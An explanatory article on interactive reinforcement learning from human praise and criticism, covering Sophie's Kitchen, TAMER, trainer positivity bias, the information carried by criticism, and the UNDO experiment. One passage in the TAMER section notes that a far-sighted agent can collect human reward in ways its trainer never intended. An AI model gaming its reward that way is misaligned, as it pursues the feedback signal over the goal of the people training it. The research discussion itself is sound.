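# Why learning agents should not treat positive and negative human feedback as mirror images

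## What does a learner assume when it turns praise and criticism into numbers?

People can train a computer program or a robot much as they train a dog, by watching what it does and signaling approval or disapproval. In this method, called interactive reinforcement learning, the program that learns is the agent and the person who gives feedback is the trainer. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues note in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) that the trainer only needs to be a good judge of performance. She does not have to write code or even be able to do the task.

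Most agents that learn from human feedback receive the trainer's verdict as a number, positive for praise and negative for criticism. They then apply learning rules designed for rewards that a programmer fixes in advance. On this scale praise and criticism look like equal opposites, but studies since the mid-2000s have found that people do not use them that way. Several groups have therefore built learners that handle the two differently.

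### Sophie's Kitchen

In a computer game, a player wants a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake in a kitchen. When Sophie picks up the flour, the player drags the mouse upwards to draw a green box on the screen. A bigger box means stronger approval, up to +1. Sophie then puts the flour straight back on the shelf, so the player drags downwards to draw a red box, which can go as low as -1.

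Thomaz (2006) describes this game in *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, her doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. She built it to find out how ordinary people teach a learning machine. Eighteen people played the first version. They could influence the robot only through the coloured boxes, and could not steer it or tell it what to do.

The state of the kitchen is everything that matters about it at one moment: where the robot stands, where each object lies, and what the bowl and the baking tray contain. In each state the robot chooses an action: it can move left or right, pick something up, put something down, or use one object on another. Its policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. The robot learns by changing that rule in response to reward, a number that arrives after an action. Human reward is reward that comes from a person's feedback.

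The latest reward alone is a poor guide. Thomaz lists one successful way to bake the cake that takes 28 actions, most of which only move things around. The agent can't bake the cake without picking up the bowl, for example, even though that step bakes nothing by itself. Reinforcement learning therefore works with the value of an action, which is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. Later rewards usually count for less in this total, because each further step into the future multiplies a reward by the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1. Thomaz set it to 0.75, so praise one step ahead counts for three quarters of its size, and praise ten steps ahead for about 6 per cent. An agent with a discount factor of 0 considers only the feedback it expects for the next action, and researchers call it a myopic learner.

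Sophie's learning rule is Q-learning, a standard method that keeps one estimated value, Q, for every pair of a state and an action. After each action the game pauses briefly so that the player can respond. Then it updates the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s is the state in which the robot acted, a is the action, r is the reward, s′ is the state that followed, and γ is the discount factor. The "max" term is the highest value among the actions available in s′. The bracketed term is the gap between the old estimate and the new one based on the latest step. The learning rate α, which Thomaz set to 0.3, is the fraction of that gap the update closes.

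Suppose that the old estimate is zero and that the agent expects no later value. Full praise gives 0 + 0.3 × (1 + 0.75 × 0 − 0) = +0.3. Full criticism gives −0.3. The robot chooses its actions at random, but with odds that depend on these values, so after praise it becomes more likely to repeat the action in that state and after criticism less likely. (The sum leaves out one detail of the real game, a built-in penalty of 0.04 for every step short of the goal, which Thomaz added to encourage short recipes. With the penalty the two results are +0.288 and −0.312. The small tilt comes from the programmer and has nothing to do with the player.)

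A symmetric learner treats criticism as praise with the sign reversed and gives silence no meaning of its own. Thomaz notes that this convention makes sense within reinforcement learning, where the aim is to maximise a sum that good things increase and bad things reduce. She accepts that agents do learn this way, but objects that the convention discards part of what a person communicates by criticising.

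### A learner that predicts the trainer

Q-learning treats the player's green and red boxes exactly as it would treat points in a game. A second design builds on the fact that a human trainer already thinks ahead. If the trainer praises Sophie for fetching the bowl, it is because she knows Sophie will need it to make the cake. The agent then doesn't need to work out the action's distant consequences, since the trainer has already considered them in her feedback.

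Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, built the TAMER framework on this idea. (The name stands for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement.) A TAMER agent learns a model that predicts, for any state and action, what feedback the trainer would give. In its basic form the agent runs through the same loop at every time step:

1. It reads the trainer's feedback since the previous step.
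2. If the feedback is anything other than zero, it subtracts its prediction from the actual feedback and shifts the model by a fraction of that error. If the feedback is zero, it leaves the model alone.
3. It looks at the new state, predicts the feedback for each available action, and takes the action with the highest prediction.

The model bases its predictions on features of a situation, such as the shape of the stack in Tetris, so feedback on one move also changes the predictions for similar moves. When the agent acts several times a second, the algorithm can't match the trainer's delayed key press to a single action, so it spreads the credit over the last few.

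TAMER is a myopic learner because it looks no further than the next piece of feedback. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, compared the discount factors in earlier work. They found that tasks with a programmed reward seldom use one below 0.9, while agents that learn from people had used anything from 0 to 0.99, with Sophie's 0.75 near the low end of the non-zero values. An agent with a long horizon can collect human reward in ways the trainer never intended, so the choice affects more than speed. Knox and Stone therefore distinguish the agent's objective, which is to maximise a quantity its designer has defined from the feedback, from the trainer's, which is to get the task done. Success at one does not guarantee success at the other.

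The simple scheme can work well. In the 2009 experiments, nine people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris with two keys, one for praise and one for criticism. By the third game the agents cleared about 66 lines per game on average, more than any of the published learners Knox and Stone compared them with had managed by that point. Those figures come from each trainer's third attempt, after two rounds of practice. Other methods that learn without a human do far better after thousands of games, clearing hundreds of thousands of lines. Still, anyone arguing against symmetric learners has to acknowledge that people with no technical background trained useful ones within a few games.

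### Four assumptions

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, note that all this work assumes human reward is compatible with the kind of reward the algorithms were made for. When the reward is programmed, the programmer decides what zero means and how bad a −1 is, every step has a reward whether or not anyone is watching, and the reward function normally stays the same throughout training. When a person supplies the numbers, these become the learner's four most important assumptions about human behaviour, and each may be false. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, argue that treating feedback as plain numbers will often lose information about the behaviour the trainer wants.

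**The learner assumes that zero is the neutral point of the trainer's scale.** MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, gave people a slider for responding to a virtual dog, with praise and treats at one end, scolding and a mild electric shock at the other, and "Do Nothing" as the zero point. Learners usually also use zero as the starting estimate for actions they have never tried. The assumption fails if a trainer gives a mediocre action mild praise just to be encouraging, because the agent will then rank that action above every untried one.

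A myopic learner can tolerate some distortion in the numbers. Knox and Stone point out in their 2009 paper that a TAMER agent does not need to predict the trainer's numbers correctly as long as it ranks the actions in each state as she would. If she gives +0.8 for good moves and +0.2 for poor ones, the agent will still settle on the good ones, provided it has tried both. But if it tries the poor move first, it predicts a positive number for that move and zero for the better one, so an agent that always takes the action with the highest prediction will keep choosing the poor move.

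The learner assumes that criticism means the opposite of praise. In the Sophie example, +1 and −1 move the same estimate by the same amount in opposite directions. Li and colleagues made the same assumption in their version of TAMER, where two keys stand for +1 and −1. The assumption fails if a red box means "put that back" or "try something else", because either message is about the next action as well as the last one.

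Both algorithms assume that a trainer's silence means nothing, but they handle it differently. Sophie's rule treats silence as a human reward of zero and still updates the action's value. If a player praises an action once and stays silent the next time, the value falls from 0.3 to 0.21, again assuming no later value and no step penalty. TAMER skips the update because, as Knox and Stone explain, the trainer may have stopped paying attention or may have left satisfied. Neither rule accounts for what a particular trainer's silence usually means. The assumption fails if she praises every correct action and says nothing about mistakes, since her silence is then a form of criticism.

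**A learner may assume that an action earns the same feedback whatever the agent did before.** TAMER's model takes in only the current state and action, not the agent's earlier performance. MacGlashan and colleagues note that TAMER and other learners of its generation all treat feedback as independent of the agent's current policy. The assumption fails if a trainer praises a beginner for a detour but criticizes the same detour once the agent knows the shorter route.

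Knox and Stone suspected that a trainer's standard is a "moving target" that rises as the agent improves, and they recommended models that update continually, so that new feedback gradually overwrites old. This helps when the standard changes slowly, but the agent still has no information about why the feedback changed. As a result, the model can treat an action that the trainer now considers normal as if it had become worse.

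### Asymmetry in people and asymmetry in the update

The word "asymmetry" refers to two different things in this literature. The first is a difference in how trainers use praise and criticism. They may praise more often than they criticise, or use criticism to convey something that praise does not, and finding out requires watching them. *Asymmetric Interpretations of Positive and Negative Human Feedback*, by Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, starts from an observation of this sort.

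A learning algorithm can itself respond differently to praise and criticism, which anyone can check by feeding it +1 and −1 and comparing the results. A designer may build in this asymmetry deliberately, as Thomaz did when she gave a later version of Sophie a rule for reversing an action after criticism. It can also arise unplanned. Suppose a TAMER agent predicts +0.3 for one action and +0.1 for another, so it chooses the first, and each update closes 30 per cent of the gap between prediction and feedback. If the trainer gives full praise (+1), the prediction rises to 0.51 and the agent keeps choosing the same action. If she gives full criticism (−1), the prediction falls to −0.09 and the agent switches to the other action. The update rule is the same in both cases, but only criticism changes the agent's choice. Knox and Stone rely on this effect for exploration, because a trainer who keeps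 criticising an unwanted action eventually pushes its predicted value below that of an alternative, which the agent then tries.

Q-learning also has a bias in the other direction, caused by the "max" in its update. For example, a state might offer two actions, both with a value of zero. If the player praises one of them, its value becomes 0.3. The next time the robot takes the step that leads to this state, the value of that step rises by 0.3 × 0.75 × 0.3, or about 0.07, without any further feedback. If the player criticises the action instead, its value becomes −0.3, but the maximum is still zero because of the other action, so the value of the earlier step does not change. Praise therefore spreads back to the actions that led to it, but criticism does so only when every action available in the state has a negative value.

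## Do people praise a learning agent more than they criticise it, and why?

Trainers in several studies have given learning agents more praise than criticism. The positivity bias is the tendency to do this even when the agent performs badly. A fair trainer would also give more praise than criticism to an agent that performs well, so counting praise and criticism doesn't show whether the agent is doing well or the trainer is lenient.

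### Sophie's first trainers

An early measurement came from Sophie's Kitchen, a game in which players train a robot to bake a cake. Thomaz and colleagues let the first 18 players train the robot for as long as they felt necessary, which took around half an hour. The players' experience with machine learning varied, averaging 3.7 on a scale from 1 (none) to 7 (a great deal). When a player thought the robot was ready, the experimenter tested whether it could bake the cake alone, and the player earned more money for a better result. All but one player succeeded.

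On average, 69.8 per cent of a player's messages were positive, or a little over two green boxes for every red one. Thomaz and colleagues at first attributed this to progress, since a robot that improves gives its trainer more to praise. But most players had already sent more green boxes than red in the first quarter of the session, well before Sophie was behaving correctly, so improvement can't explain the early imbalance. The paper shows this result only as a pair of bars for each player, with no average or statistical test for that quarter.

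The rules of the game may have raised the share of praise. According to the written instructions, which Thomaz reprints in her thesis, the game responded automatically to the two extreme outcomes. If Sophie did something ruinous, such as putting the spoon in the oven, the word "Disaster" flashed on the screen and the robot received a negative message. A finished cake brought a positive message. Players therefore had less need to criticise the worst mistakes or praise a finished cake, but early in training disasters are much more common than cakes. In a later online version with a shorter recipe, the standard robot failed about six times before its first success. The game logged disasters and goals separately from the players' own messages, so the figure of 30 per cent negative feedback probably excludes a good deal of criticism that the game gave automatically.

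### Spoken feedback

Knierim, Mitra and colleagues (2024), in *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning*, found the same bias in speech, though not in every trainer. Fourteen people trained a small robot to cross a grid and fetch a nut for a squirrel while avoiding three bombs. They could say only "yes" and "no". They believed the robot was learning from their words and tone of voice, but a second participant was secretly steering it with the arrow keys. This person could hear the trainer but saw only a bare grid and knew nothing about the task. Knierim and colleagues used a human operator because they did not yet have an algorithm that could respond to tone. In early trials with a robot that followed fixed routes, trainers had adapted to its unresponsiveness by speaking less expressively.

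Five of the 14 trainers said "yes" significantly more often than "no", and the other nine showed no significant difference. Positive feedback was significantly more common over the whole group. This supports a general tendency towards praise, but a designer who assumed every trainer has it would be wrong about many of them.

For 13 of the 14 trainers, the recordings also showed a significant difference in loudness and energy between "yes" and "no", and Knierim and colleagues conclude that people spoke louder when they criticised. Pitch differed significantly for only seven. Some of the difference in loudness may come from the words themselves, since loudness was averaged over the whole word and "yes" ends in a quiet hiss, while "no" is mostly vowel. Still, the result suggests that criticism can be less frequent than praise but stronger.

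Most of a player's messages can be positive even when their total is negative. Sophie's players could choose the size of each box, so a player might send seven small green boxes of +0.2 and three full red ones of −1. That feedback would be 70 per cent positive by count but would add up to −1.6. Thomaz and colleagues report how many messages of each kind the players sent but not how large they were, so we can't tell from their figure whether the robot received a positive total.

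The instructions in the speech study may also have made the trainers gentler. Knierim and colleagues asked them to speak as they would to a two-year-old child, in order to draw out a richer tone of voice. Most adults would probably encourage a toddler more readily than a computer program.

### What a raw ratio cannot show

Suppose that an agent gets 70 of its 100 actions right, and its trainer praises every correct action and criticises every mistake. Her feedback is 70 per cent positive, almost exactly the Sophie figure, and she has no bias at all. Two other trainers could produce the same share in very different ways, as these invented numbers show:

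| | Even-handed trainer | Trainer who lets mistakes pass | Trainer who praises mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct actions out of 100 | 70 | 50 | 40 |
| Correct actions she praises | 70 | 50 | 40 |
| Mistakes she criticises | 30 | 21 | 30 |
| Mistakes she praises | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Mistakes she passes over in silence | 0 | 29 | 0 |
| Positive share of her feedback | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The even-handed trainer causes no problems for a symmetric learner. The trainer who lets mistakes pass gives accurate feedback, but the learner gets no explicit signal about more than half of its errors. The trainer who praises mistakes gives a positive number to half of the actions she wants the agent to drop. To distinguish these trainers, a researcher has to judge each action and then measure how often good actions received praise and bad ones received criticism.

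A second, smaller study by Knierim and colleagues shows how good performance can raise the ratio of praise to criticism. One person played three Atari games for ten minutes each and said "yes" or "no" while playing, so that an agent could learn from both the play and the commentary. "Yes" took up significantly more time than "no" in all three games. The player was trying to do well and mostly kept "no" for rare events such as losing points or dying, so good play alone could explain the imbalance.

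Sophie's competence is less likely to explain the surplus of praise in the first quarter, but it is hard to say how much praise an untrained robot deserves. Sophie has between two and seven possible actions in each state, and many of them are harmless. A robot that moves at random will sometimes pick up the flour or turn towards the table, and a fair trainer might well approve. Thomaz and colleagues didn't score whether each action deserved praise, so the first-quarter check shows that learning did not cause the bias, but not how large the bias was. In the speech study, Knierim and colleagues came closer to a proper baseline by calculating how good each of the robot's moves was, but they used the result to study tone of voice and did not report how often good moves received a "yes".

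In *The carrot and the stick*, Bartneck, Reichenbach and Carpenter (2008) controlled the partner's performance directly. Participants played a computer game in teams of two, with each partner naming or counting objects in pictures. The partner made errors on either 20 or 40 per cent of the 20 pictures in a trial. Participants could award plus points after the partner's correct answers and minus points after wrong ones. Bartneck and colleagues divided the number of times a participant gave praise by the number of correct answers, and the number of punishments by the number of wrong answers. They needed these ratios because a partner with a 20 per cent error rate gave the participant 16 chances to praise and only four to punish, so raw counts could make participants look more generous than they were.

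### Encouragement for a social partner

Thomaz and colleagues suggest that players treated Sophie as a social being who needed encouragement. People may feel bad about criticising such a character, or feel that a good teacher should encourage a pupil as well as correct its mistakes. If so, some of the praise is meant to raise the pupil's morale and gives little information about its last action.

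They stress that people behaved socially even though the robot had no behaviour designed to bring this out. But the instructions helped bring it out by presenting the robot as a character. They named it Sophie, described it as having "a mind of its own", and explained a message about a particular object with the words "Hey Sophie, this is what I'm talking about". Players might have given less encouragement to the same learning algorithm behind a plain control panel.

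If social feeling drives the bias, people should be more generous to partners that look alive than to machines. Bartneck and colleagues tested this with 12 students, who were each meant to believe that they had five partners in turn: a person, a computer, a machine-like robot, a very humanlike robot, and AIBO, Sony's robot dog. An on-screen picture introduced each robot. Some comparisons fit this prediction. When partners made few errors, participants punished AIBO less often than they punished the person or the computer. When partners made many errors, participants gave the humanlike robot more points for a correct answer than they gave the computer. However, the overall differences between partners were not statistically significant, and hardly any participants believed that they had played with a robot.

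A second experiment used AIBO itself, either in the room or on the screen. This time the participants praised the robot dog more than they praised a human partner, but punished both equally. They were not aware of doing so. Bartneck and colleagues conclude that robots that adapt to their users should give particular attention to praise.

This result fits the encouragement account only partly. If people praised a robot because they saw it as a social partner, they should have praised a human teammate at least as much. The extra praise looks more like the allowance people make for a pet or a small child. Participants may instead have been rewarding effort, because Bartneck and colleagues had told those in the first experiment that the pictures would be much harder for computers and robots than for people. But the same warning applied to the computer, which participants treated much like the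 human partner, so difficulty alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

A more direct test is to give players another way to encourage the robot. Thomaz and colleagues announced a new version of Sophie's Kitchen that would separate feedback on the task ("That was good!") from general motivation ("Doing good Sophie!"). If the surplus of green boxes came from players trying to motivate the robot, it should shrink in that version.

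Thomaz and Breazeal reported the experiment in their 2008 article "Teachable robots". According to a summary by MacQuarrie (2012), players in this version could reward the robot directly as well as the world around it, and this evened out the amounts of positive and negative feedback. The encouragement account predicts this result, which is the strongest evidence for it. The summary does not give the size of the change or specify whether "evened out" refers to the task feedback alone or to both channels together. If it refers to the task feedback alone, players may have been just as encouraging as before but directed their encouragement at the robot. That would still be useful to a designer, because the task feedback given to the learning algorithm would contain less encouragement.

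### A belief that praise teaches better

In interviews after the game, some players told Thomaz and colleagues that they thought the robot, Sophie, would learn better from positive feedback. Players earned more if Sophie performed well, so those who believed this had a financial reason to praise the robot, even if they felt no affection for it.

The interviews can't show how common the belief was, because a person who didn't mention it may still have held it. They were informal conversations in which the experimenter asked no set questions, and none of the 18 items on the written questionnaire was about praise or criticism.

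People also misjudge how often they give feedback. Bartneck and colleagues asked participants to estimate how often they had praised and punished each partner. Participants overestimated how often they had punished partners that made few errors, and underestimated it for partners that made many. They underestimated how often they had praised at both error rates. People's explanations of why they praised may also be mistaken.

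This explanation is hard to distinguish from encouragement, because both predict more praise than criticism from the start. The separate channel for encouragement could help. A player who thinks praise teaches better has no reason to praise good actions less when she can also cheer the robot on. If her task feedback becomes more balanced once she has the second channel, her earlier praise was probably meant to motivate. Players' knowledge of machine learning could provide another test, since someone who knows that Sophie's algorithm learns from −1 as readily as from +1 has less reason to think praise works better. Thomaz and colleagues asked players about their experience with machine learning, but did not report whether the more expert players gave a more even mix of praise and criticism.

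### A feeling that criticism has no effect

Players may also have stopped criticising because it didn't seem to work. A red box changes Sophie's estimates at once, but the robot carries on, and the player may not see any difference until it next reaches the same state. Thomaz and colleagues point out that praise produces no immediate reaction either, but that this matters less. A robot that carries on after praise seems to have understood, but after criticism it seems to be ignoring its teacher.

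Players in the same study did give up on signals that appeared useless. The game let them attach a message to a particular object, but the algorithm ignored which object they chose. Many players tried these messages at first and then stopped using them, and several said in the interviews that the messages "did not seem to be working".

Disappointment with criticism doesn't explain the timing of the bias so well. Most players already favoured praise in the first quarter, but if disappointment were the cause, they should have started with a fairly even mix and moved towards praise as they lost patience. They may have given up on criticism very quickly, but a count for each quarter can't show that. The speech study is also difficult to explain this way, because the robot's human operator could respond to a "no" at the very next step and the group still said "yes" more often.

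The later version of Sophie responded visibly to criticism by reversing the criticised action. Thomaz and colleagues had expected this to make feedback more balanced and the robot seem more responsive. In a study with 97 online players, Thomaz tested whether the change improved learning, but her results do not include the proportion of praise. According to MacQuarrie's summary of the 2008 article, the change helped players feel that the robot was not ignoring their negative feedback. This is evidence that players had felt ignored before, but it does not show how much criticism they had held back as a result.

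### Praise for something the agent has not done yet

Fifteen of the 18 players sent messages about the bowl or the baking tray while it sat empty on the shelf, apparently to get Sophie to pick it up, not to judge what the robot had already done. The green boxes among these messages still add to the count of praise.

This could especially inflate the first-quarter figures, because players used messages about objects most at the beginning. An untrained robot also needs the most direction, so some of the apparent generosity towards a poor performer may be an attempt to tell it what to do next.

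But advance guidance can also be negative. Some players said they used messages about objects to mark what Sophie should avoid as well as what it should use, and a red box on the wrong ingredient would add to the criticism. Measuring how much guidance contributes to the bias would require a count without these messages, which Thomaz and colleagues do not report. Guidance also does not easily explain the speech study, because the trainers could not point at anything with "yes" and "no". They could still have said "yes" to urge the robot on as it turned towards the nut.

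Encouragement has the best support of the four explanations, because it is the only one where changing the game reportedly shifted the balance of praise and criticism. The others could still contribute, and a player could have had several motives at once.

### Whether feedback fades during training

The balance of feedback also depends on when researchers measure it, because trainers change their habits as they train. Users of Cobot, a software agent that took part in an online chat community around 2000, could reward or punish it for what it did, and they reportedly gave less feedback over time. Thomaz and colleagues therefore expected Sophie's players to get used to the game and respond less.

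Players instead sent feedback more often as the first three quarters of the session went on. They averaged 0.77 messages per robot action over the whole session, but by the third quarter many were sending close to one per action, and some sent more. In the interviews, players said they gave more feedback once they realised it was helping, even though the robot didn't react at once. Many described Sophie as learning in stages, with sudden large improvements. This is a fair description of Q-learning, where the effects of earlier feedback often become visible only when the robot starts the task again.

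Both patterns can be true because the circumstances were so different. A player in Sophie's Kitchen had one pupil, a clear goal, about half an hour, and a payment that depended on the result. Cobot's users had an open-ended conversation with no final test, and the novelty could wear off. The trend that Thomaz and colleagues report stops after the third quarter, so it can't show whether players eased off once the robot could bake the cake.

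Later researchers cite the work on Cobot as showing that people stop praising an agent once it appears to have learned the task. A trainer with this habit gives plenty of praise while the agent is improving and very little when it performs best. Sophie's rule treats silence as a reward of zero, so the value of a well-learned action would start to fall once the trainer was satisfied and stopped praising it.

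## What does criticism tell a learner that praise does not?

Suppose Sophie, the simulated robot in the cake-baking game, has four possible actions, exactly one of which is correct. The robot has no information yet, so each action has a 25 per cent chance of being correct. The player means to praise the correct action and criticise the others, but gives the wrong feedback 8.5 per cent of the time. These numbers are illustrative. The robot tries one action and receives either praise or criticism.

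Praise can come about in two ways. The action may be correct and the player may respond as she intended, which has a probability of 0.25 × 0.915 = 0.229. Or the action may be wrong and the player may slip, which has a probability of 0.75 × 0.085 = 0.064. The chance that a praised action is correct is therefore:

0.229 / (0.229 + 0.064) = 0.78

The same reasoning gives the chance that a criticised action is correct after all:

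(0.25 × 0.085) / (0.25 × 0.085 + 0.75 × 0.915) = 0.021 / 0.708 = 0.03

One praise gives the robot a strong candidate for the right action, whereas one criticism lets it almost rule out the action it tried. The other three actions then share the remaining 97 per cent of the probability equally, at about 32 per cent each, so the robot has little idea which to choose.

Information theory offers a way to measure this difference. The robot's uncertainty in bits is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each action's chance of being correct. A coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and a choice among four equally likely actions has two. After praise, the robot's uncertainty is about 1.1 bits, with 0.28 from the chosen action and 0.82 from the other three. After criticism, it is about 1.7 bits, with 0.15 from the chosen action and 1.58 from the other three.

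| | Before feedback | After one praise | After one criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the chosen action is correct | 25% | 78% | 3% |
| Chance for each of the other three | 25% | 7% | 32% |
| Uncertainty in bits | 2.00 | 1.10 | 1.73 |
| Information gained in bits | | 0.90 | 0.27 |

The difference between what praise and criticism tell a learner depends on the number of actions. With only two, criticising one amounts to praising the other. Either message leaves one action with a 91.5 per cent chance of being correct and the other with 8.5 per cent, and gives 0.58 bits of information. With ten actions, of which one is correct, praise gives about 0.88 bits and criticism only 0.10.

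How much a learner can infer from criticism also depends on how many actions are acceptable. If three of the four are acceptable and one is a mistake, the figures are reversed. Criticism then raises the chance that the chosen action is the mistake from 25 to 78 per cent, while praise gives little information. Criticism therefore guides a learner very well when most of the available actions are harmless, but poorly when most are wrong.

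None of this requires the learner to treat praise and criticism differently. In the original example, praise multiplies the odds of the chosen action against each alternative by 0.915 / 0.085, or about 10.8, and criticism divides them by the same number. A symmetric learner could add a fixed amount to an action's score after praise, subtract it after criticism, and get all these probabilities right. The arithmetic explains why a criticised learner still needs help, but a minus sign misrepresents what the player meant only if she meant more than "not that one".

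### A verdict and a request

Thomaz argues that trainers use praise to comment on what the agent did, but use criticism to say both that the action was bad and that the agent is now in a bad situation and should do something about it. Thomaz and colleagues later described negative feedback as being about both the past and "intentions for future action". If Sophie picks up the spoon when it needs the bowl, a red box would then mean both "you shouldn't have picked that up" and "put it back".

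Standard Q-learning uses only the judgment that an action was bad, and the robot, Sophie, acts on that judgment only when it next reaches the same state. The kitchen has around 10,000 states, according to Thomaz and colleagues, so this may take a long time. In the meantime, the criticism has no influence on what Sophie does with the spoon it is holding.

In an early paper with Breazeal, Thomaz accepts that it is often useful for an agent to respond slowly to rewards, because an agent that reacts strongly to every reward explores badly. But she argues that a well-meaning human teacher is a special case and that the agent should respond to the teacher's criticism at once.

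The evidence that trainers mean criticism as a request is indirect. Thomaz starts from the finding that Sophie's players praised more often than they criticised, but this doesn't show what they wanted to happen next when they criticised. She also cites brain research in which positive and negative reinforcement activated different sides of the amygdala, and a separate region produced signals when people made errors. She acknowledges that these findings do not establish how a learning algorithm should treat criticism, or why. The claim that criticism is a request is mostly an intuition about teaching, and she built two learners to test it.

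### Leonardo waits for the correction

Leonardo is a robot with a mobile face and ears that learns tasks through conversation, such as turning on a set of coloured buttons. When its teacher asks for a task it already knows, it may have several hypotheses about the goal. If it learned "turn the buttons on" with two buttons in front of it, the goal could be to turn on those two or every button present. Leonardo acts on the most likely hypothesis. If it gives that hypothesis a likelihood below 0.5, it looks back and forth between the teacher and the object to show that it is unsure. When it has finished, it leans forward with its ears up and waits.

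If the teacher says "good job", Leonardo counts one more example in support of the hypothesis it used. If she says "not quite", the robot expects her to lead it through the rest of the task, and it doesn't just take an example away. Suppose there are three buttons and Leonardo has pressed two. The teacher tells it to press the third, and it combines all three presses into a single new example of the task done correctly. It then works out which goals fit that example. Goals already on its list gain support, and it adds any new ones.

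*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines a correction as a change to imperfect behaviour that produces a version the person prefers. If ξ is what the agent did and Δξ is the change, then ξ + Δξ is better than ξ. A bare "no" implies that some better version exists but doesn't specify the change. Leonardo's teacher supplies the change, so Leonardo, unlike the robot in the four-action example, doesn't have to guess among the remaining alternatives.

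Thomaz justifies this response with a theory about conversation. Leonardo's lean forward serves as a question about whether it did the right thing, and a partner who cares about the shared task will not just answer "no". The design relies on this cooperation, so Leonardo has nothing to learn from a teacher who says "no" and walks away, or who can recognise a mistake but doesn't know how to fix it. Thomaz describes how refinement works but reports a controlled comparison only for her other learner.

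### Sophie reverses its last action

Sophie's players can't talk the robot through a correction, so the modified game has to guess what they want. It assumes that they would like the robot to take back what it just did. Thomaz calls this behaviour UNDO. At every step the program works as follows:

1. If the last reward was below −0.25 and the last action has an opposite, the robot takes the opposite action.
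2. Otherwise it chooses in the same way as the standard robot.
3. It carries out the action, pauses briefly for the player's response, and updates the action's value with the ordinary Q-learning rule.

Turning left is the opposite of turning right, and putting an object down is the opposite of picking it up. Using one object on another has no opposite. For example, Sophie can't get the eggs back out of the bowl. The threshold keeps Sophie from reacting to a faint red box or to the built-in penalty of 0.04 per step.

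The third step is the same for praise and criticism, so this version of Sophie still learns its values symmetrically. Only the choice of the next action differs. If a player sends −0.8 after Sophie picks up the spoon, the value of picking it up falls by the usual fraction and the robot puts the spoon down. If the player sends +0.8, the value rises and the robot goes on to choose its next action.

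The rule can also fail when the player criticises the reversal too, perhaps because she wanted Sophie to do something else with the spoon. The program then reverses the reversal, so Sophie picks up the spoon again, repeating the action the player first criticised.

### The UNDO experiment

Thomaz tested the rule with 97 people who played the game on the web. They trained either the standard robot or the one with UNDO until they thought it could bake the cake, then pressed a button to test it. Their score depended on how few actions the robot needed. In the results below, a failure is an attempt that ended in a disaster, such as putting the eggs in the oven.

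| Average per player | Standard robot | Robot with UNDO | Reduction | p (one-tailed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 6.94 | 4.37 | 37% | < .001 |
| Failures before first success | 6.4 | 3.87 | 40% | < .001 |
| Actions to first success | 208.86 | 164.93 | 21% | .01 |
| Total actions | 255.68 | 224.2 | 12% | .095 |
| Different states visited | 48.3 | 42 | 13% | .01 |

The p-value is the chance of finding a difference at least this large if the two versions were really equally good. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below .05, so the difference in total actions is not significant. Thomaz also used one-tailed tests, which look for a difference only in the direction the researcher expected. A two-tailed test would roughly double each p-value, which matters little for the results for failures but raises the figure for actions to first success to about .03 and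 for total actions to about .19. Because the experiment had five measures, a stricter threshold of .01 might be appropriate for each, and only the two results for failures meet it.

Those two results reflect the same benefit, which came entirely before players' first success. Subtracting the second row from the first shows that players had about half a failure each after that success, whichever robot they trained. Players with the UNDO robot then carried on for longer, about 59 actions against 47, which used up some of the time they had saved. Shorter training doesn't fully explain the reduction in failures, because the standard robot failed about once every 37 actions and the UNDO robot about once every 51.

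Thomaz compared how training went in the two versions but did not report the trained robots' scores. UNDO made training safer and probably led to the first cake sooner, but we don't know whether it also made the robots better at baking.

### Did the robot understand its trainer?

The experiment shows that reversing criticised actions helps. It doesn't follow that players were asking for a reversal.

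The four-action example suggests a simpler reason why going back helps. A criticism applies to the state the robot was in before it acted, but the robot has since moved to another state, where that information is useless. Going back lets it try one of the other actions in the state where it has just ruled one out. This would help even if every red box meant only "that was wrong".

Reversal could also make exploration safer for reasons unrelated to human feedback. Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, gave a Q-learning agent a similar ability without a human trainer. Whenever an outcome was much worse than predicted, the program returned the agent to its previous state. Falls decreased from 2.2 to 0.004 per episode in a cliff-walking game, and illegal pick-ups and drop-offs decreased from 110 to 0.07 per episode in a taxi game. Rollback alone worked as well as the full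 method or slightly better.

These reductions are less impressive than they look. In the taxi game, the program rolled the agent back about 111 times per episode, almost exactly as often as the ordinary agent made an illegal move. The agent apparently kept attempting such moves, and the program kept cancelling them. The agent didn't finish faster either, averaging 699 steps against 682 without rollback. Sophie has no such protection, because a disaster ends the attempt and the robot can't reverse it. The robot's UNDO rule can prevent disasters only if players criticise the steps leading to them. Sorstkins and colleagues show that reversal alone can reduce failures, but the reduction in Sophie's Kitchen also depended on players sending red boxes at the right moments.

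Players may also have behaved differently. When a robot visibly reacts to criticism, its trainer has a reason to keep criticizing, so the UNDO robot may have received better feedback as well as made better use of it. To find out what players meant, a researcher could stop the game after a red box and ask what Sophie should do next. If most people answered "put it back", the case for interpreting criticism as UNDO would be much stronger.

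The approach works only for tasks in which the agent can reverse its actions. Sophie's recipe suits it well, since most of the steps are moving around and carrying things. Timing matters too, even for reversible actions. *RoboThink* (2026) describes a robot whose movements come from one model while a language model supervises. When the supervisor detects, without human criticism, that it has passed on the wrong instruction, it rewrites the instruction and the robot undoes the movements it has made so far. But the reversal comes too late if the robot starts undoing them only after the supervisor has reported that it is off task.

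### Praise for what comes next

Trainers also use praise to influence the next action. Of Sophie's first 18 players, 15 sent messages about the empty bowl or baking tray, and Thomaz calls such messages anticipatory rewards. An empty bowl on the shelf is where it started and isn't part of a finished recipe, so a player who attaches a green box to it can't be approving of anything Sophie has done.

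Other evidence from the same study supports this. For eight of the players, fewer than half of the messages about objects concerned the object Sophie had last used.

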